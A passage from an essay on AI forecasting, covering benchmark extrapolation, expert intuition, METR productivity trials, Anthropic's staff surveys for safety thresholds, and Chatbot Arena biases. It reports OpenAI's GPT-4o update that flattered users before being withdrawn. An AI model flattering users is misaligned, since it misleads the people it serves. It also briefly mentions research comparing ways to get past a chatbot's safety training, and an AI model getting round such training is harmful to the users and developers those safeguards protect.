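by the end of the year. That is exactly the experts' median, whether or not they worked it out this way. If it doubled every four months, as more recent estimates suggest, it would reach 6.4 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of 6. Then on May 8 METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours, so the starting point was out of date before the survey had even closed.

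Forecasters also misread percentages. Todd admits that he didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Adding two points a year gives 14% after five more years. But if the *odds* of solving a problem double every year, as they roughly did in the first year, the score goes

4% → 8% → 14% → 25% → 40% → 57%.

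Someone who extends the score in a straight line will forecast slightly too low for the first year or two, and then far too low. Near the top of the scale, the same method gives forecasts that are too high, because going from 90% to 95% also takes a doubling of the odds. This may explain why the AI Digest's readers were too high on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was already 72% after OpenAI announced its o3 model, and some readers expected the fast rise through the middle of the scale to continue nearly to the top. Reaching 88% would have required the odds to almost triple, but they rose by about two-thirds.

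The revenue forecasts also started from an outdated figure. The survey put the three companies' combined revenue at $4.7 billion a year, but this used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given $22 billion. The old figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall, and the rest is because people didn't expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

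Forecasters also misjudged people and institutions. Some of the AI Digest's readers thought that companies wouldn't publish high Cybench scores, since doing so would draw attention to their models' ability to hack. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar mistake when they underestimated training spending. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought that finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers.

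Several of these errors could have affected nearly everyone at once. Most forecasters looked at the same charts and past growth rates, and many surveys showed every respondent the same starting figure above the question.

### What a shared error does to the pool

A pooled forecast can't be higher than the highest forecast in the pool unless some weights are negative. The three LEAP groups' median forecasts for METR's time horizon were 3, 3.4 and 3.5 hours, so pooling those medians with non-negative weights could not have produced a forecast of 6 hours.

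The Olympiad question shows what this does to a probability. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold by July 2025 and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%:

| Pool | Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.5% | 0.89 | −2.9 |
| All the weight on the experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.5 |
| Equal weights, then squared odds | 0.3% | 0.99 | −5.7 |

Even knowing which group was better would hardly have improved the forecast. A forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25. An analyst would have needed a weight of about 7.6 on the experts and −6.6 on the superforecasters to reach 50% from these two forecasts, and nobody could have defended those weights in 2022.

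Extremizing made the pooled forecast worse because the group was wrong and the formula made its forecast more confident. It would have raised the forecast only if the analyst had used a starting probability below 5.5%. With a starting probability of 1%, for example, squaring the change in the odds gives about 25%. But to justify this, she would have had to start out thinking AI was less likely to win gold than the forecasters did, and to believe that each of them had found separate evidence in its favour.

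Pivoting can produce an estimate outside the range of the individual forecasts, but it relies on forecasters knowing what information they share. In 2022, few forecasters would have said that everyone, including themselves, was underestimating AI progress.

These limits apply to the group medians, and some individuals' forecasts were much higher. A quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, and an analyst who gave them most of the weight could have raised the pooled forecast. The analyst would have had to identify them in advance, and a good record isn't always enough for that. Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest's survey for 2025. In January 2026 she forecast that METR's 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that by early March this already looked clearly too conservative.

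An analyst could instead correct the pooled forecast directly. The AI Digest's readers forecast $16 billion of revenue for 2025, and the result was 1.9 times as high. Multiplying the superforecasters' $90 billion for the end of 2026 by 1.9 gives $171 billion, which may well turn out closer, since OpenAI and Anthropic had passed $90 billion by July. But scaling up the forecasts of SWE-bench Verified and public concern would have made them worse, because they were already too high. Scaling up can also go too far on revenue. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and he now thinks this is the one forecast where he may have been too optimistic.

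## Can users' impressions stand in for measured AI capability?

Some of the forecasts in the last section went wrong because they started from an outdated figure for what AI could already do. When no good figure exists, forecasters usually start from their impressions from using the systems. These impressions are probably reliable for tasks whose results people check within minutes. But people have been much worse at judging how much AI speeds up their work, which many forecasts of AI research depend on.

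### When can people trust an intuition?

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must have regular cues to what will happen, and the expert needs enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. The expert doesn't need to be able to name the cues. Nurses in a neonatal unit could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders have no such cues, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

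Feeling sure of a judgement doesn't make it reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and was convinced he knew how each would perform. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as convinced about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, not on how good it is. Ten enthusiastic posts about the same demonstration can therefore make someone very confident about a new AI model.

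Some judgements about AI meet both conditions. A programmer who asks a model for a short function and runs the tests finds out within minutes whether it works, and she may do this dozens of times a day. She should become good at predicting which requests the model can handle, at least until its developer replaces it. But she never sees the same task done without the model, so she gets no feedback on how much time it saves her. Nobody has any practice at judging when HLMI will arrive.

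Experience can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease. AI users have a milder version of this problem. People who write fluently about a subject usually know something about it, but a language model can write fluently about anything. A user who accepts its answers without checking will remember the wrong ones as successes too.

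### How much faster did developers think they were?

METR tested one of these impressions directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it.

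The researchers also described the experiment to 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists, and paid them more the closer their predictions came to the result:

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
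| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The programmers had used AI on their own projects for weeks and still got the direction of its effect wrong. Yet they were good at judging which tasks would take longer, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise, and they think most professionals have it. Years of similar work had presumably taught the programmers which tasks take long, but nothing had taught them how AI changed those times.

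Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Several said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge about their projects that they had built up over years.

The trial's gap of 39 percentage points between what the participants believed and what the researchers measured is a more lasting result than the slowdown itself. The trial doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, because it had only 16 participants, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower, and the tools were those of early 2025. People who know a huge old project very well also probably have the least to gain from AI.

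### Why did the experiment become harder to run?

METR started a second round in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the original group's time by 18% and the new group's by 4%. Both confidence intervals include no effect (38% faster to 9% slower for the original group, and 15% faster to 9% slower for the new one). METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the programmers who benefited most were avoiding the experiment.

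Some developers refused to take part in METR's experiment because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts three of them to 12 minutes each but makes no difference to the other seven, saving her 24% of her time overall. If she withholds those three tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

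Other programmers ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to adjust an overall speed-up of 6% for the missing tasks and people. Under assumptions chosen to favour large speed-ups, the figure rises to 20%, which is still far below what many users report.

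People who turn down paid work because it means giving up AI half the time evidently value AI, but they may value it because it makes work less tiring. Some participants in the first trial said that working with AI took less effort even though it didn't make them faster.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. It asked about speed and value separately, because AI can lead people to do things that wouldn't otherwise be worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not improve her project much. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

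METR has some doubts about even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people said on at least two questions that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

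A newer METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI models, so nobody had to give up AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But it gives forecasters a comparison between two models on the same work, which users' impressions rarely provide.

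### Can researchers tell which ideas will work?

AI researchers also have intuitions about each other's ideas, which they sometimes call research taste. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen and colleagues asked experts which of two competing ideas, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training, would score better on a set of benchmarks. They checked the answers against published papers. On pairs of ideas about language processing, 25 experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also trained a language model on about 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right 64.4% of the time.

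The experts' result is uncertain because it comes from only 45 pairs. The two percentages correspond to 22 and 29 correct answers, and people who are right 60% of the time could score 49% on that many pairs by chance. The experts were judging short descriptions of other people's ideas. They might do better in their own laboratory, where they know who will run the experiment and what has already failed.

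A researcher may wait months to learn whether an idea works, and she seldom learns what would have happened to the ideas she rejected. The trained model, however, got thousands of answers in a short time, an advantage that Kahneman and Klein would recognise. Without this training, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 were no better than chance, even when they could search the same papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later applied the same approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

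The trained model's method of weighing evidence is unstated, like the experts'. Wen and colleagues could trust the model more because they had measured its accuracy, including on unpublished projects, where it was right 63.6% of the time.

### Staff surveys and safety thresholds

AI companies use their employees' impressions for decisions with much higher stakes. Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once its models reach certain thresholds, one of which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company had automated tests for this ability, but by late 2025 its models did so well that the tests could no longer rule it out.

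For the system card (the safety report that comes with a model) of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic therefore surveyed 18 of its staff, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool. The median estimate was that the model made them 2 times as productive, and the mean was 3.2 times. None thought it could do the entry-level researcher's whole job. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 people whether better supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months. None thought so, and Anthropic wrote that its decision rested mainly on this survey.

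Sixteen people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, and 17% of its staff disagreed with them, there would be a 5% chance that all 16 gave the same answer. A larger survey would fix this, but not the lack of feedback. None of the 16 had seen a model replace an entry-level researcher, so they had no cases to learn from. They also worked for a company that would face extra costs if they said yes.

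METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and concluded that the report's survey results gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way the survey presented them, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers. In the full review, METR adds that the report relied heavily on evidence the public couldn't see, including the survey.

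Anthropic's later polls reached more people, with 130 answering one on Slack for the Mythos system card, and respondents reported larger productivity gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by October 2026 users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR measured an overall speed-up at the company of only about twofold.

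The two figures measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Suppose half the work of developing a model consists of things AI can't speed up, such as waiting for training runs, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast. Development as a whole then goes

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.8 times as fast.

METR gave the polls very little weight for this reason and because, as Infobae reports, staff had put little effort into their answers. The forum commenter wunan had disbelieved an earlier and much lower set of self-reports, citing METR's 2025 trial.

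The measured figure isn't exact either. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

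Staff at least got the direction right, and some outsiders' estimates were too low. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Outsiders had seen only the released models, but much of the acceleration showed up in unreleased ones. An analyst who ignored the staff because they exaggerate would have missed that acceleration.

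Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. For everyone else, METR's conclusion is therefore partly a tacit judgement. The same access led METR to disagree with Anthropic about the company's early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed that threshold.

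### What if the model does the rating?

Anthropic has also tried using ratings from its models in place of its staff's impressions. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development included an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

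A model can rate thousands of pieces of work by the same written standard, which no staff survey can do. If Anthropic keeps the same rater, the trend may be informative even if the ratings are too high or too low. But a model may favour work by similar models, and it has had no more feedback than the staff on what counts as leading a project. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects because researchers now start many small ones that they wouldn't have started before.

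METR ran into similar problems when it used a language model to estimate time savings. For a February note (METR, 2026), a researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, too wide a spread to be much use in a forecast. Epoch AI made similar estimates for users of OpenAI's Codex and regards such estimates as an upper limit, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built something else rather than spend weeks reproducing the same code by hand.

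### Votes without reasons

The largest collection of impressions about AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers in Berkeley started in 2023. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. She doesn't have to give a reason. The site then finds the ratings that best fit everyone's votes under the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

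where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. If A leads by 100 points, this gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 64%. So even with a lead that looks large on the leaderboard, A loses more than a third of the votes. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model would change none of the predictions.

This kind of voting pools people's judgements equally, and nobody states how they weighed the evidence. It works reasonably well for finding out what people like. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked experts to judge some of the same pairs of answers as the voters. The experts agreed with the voters 72% to 83% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

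But people may like an answer because of how it looks. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and one wins 57% of the votes because it writes longer answers. The formula gives it a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.57/0.43) = 49 points. In 2024 the site's researchers added differences in length, headings, lists and bold text to the formula as separate terms, so that these no longer raised a model's rating. Length had the biggest effect. Some small models with a chatty style, including GPT-4o mini, fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction may remove too much, though, because some answers are longer for a good reason.

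Companies can also choose which of their models to show. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each get a rating that is typically off by 10 points, the best of them will come out about 20 points too high. New votes after the release would correct that kind of luck, but not the error that arises when a company enters the version voters find most charming and then releases another. Meta entered a special chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place in April 2025. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

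Users' preferences can also conflict with experts' impressions. The same month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users. People in trials had liked the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it relied on the trial results. It withdrew the update within days and later wrote that this had been the wrong decision. The testers had judged many models, so they probably came closer to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions than the users who preferred the flattering version.

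### Asking computer scientists to rate AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tried to get more careful impressions from experts. It wanted to tell education ministries how AI compared with human skills, but benchmarks covered narrow tasks and often lacked human scores. So it showed computer scientists questions from its own tests of adults and schoolchildren and asked whether AI could answer them. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the method changed over several rounds.

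In the 2016 pilot, experts met for two days and discussed an adult skills test. This was expensive and left them little time to think alone. From 2021 the project used a modified Delphi method, in which a core group of 10 to 15 experts also met online for three hours. Many said in the meeting that they would now answer differently, but nobody changed their ratings when the project invited them to do so afterwards. The average ratings therefore missed part of what the experts had learned, and the project had to add a written account of the discussion.

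The experts largely agreed about reading but not about mathematics. They disagreed partly because they knew about different systems, and a single specialist might be the only one aware of a program that could do a certain task. They also interpreted the question differently, with some imagining a system built for one type of problem and others a single system that could handle the whole test. If half the group says that a narrow system can answer 90% of the questions, and the other half says that a general one can answer 30%, the average of 60% isn't an accurate estimate for either kind of system.

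The project responded by explaining the task in more detail and bringing in specialists in AI and mathematics. This made it clearer what the experts disagreed about, but didn't bring them to agreement. The project also tried a much larger panel for a school science test, contacting about 170 experts and offering some of them €800, co-authorship of a report, or both.

Baret and colleagues note that what AI can do today, unlike what it will do in the future, should be knowable, so disagreement about it is a warning for anyone who pools forecasts. Two experts may predict different dates for the same milestone only because they began with different systems in mind.

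In 2025 the OECD published a different kind of measure, with nine scales for abilities such as language, vision and problem solving. Each scale has five levels, with a description of what a system at each level can do. Experts still decide which level AI has reached, but they have to match benchmark results and other published evidence to the descriptions, so anyone who disagrees with a rating can see the evidence for it.
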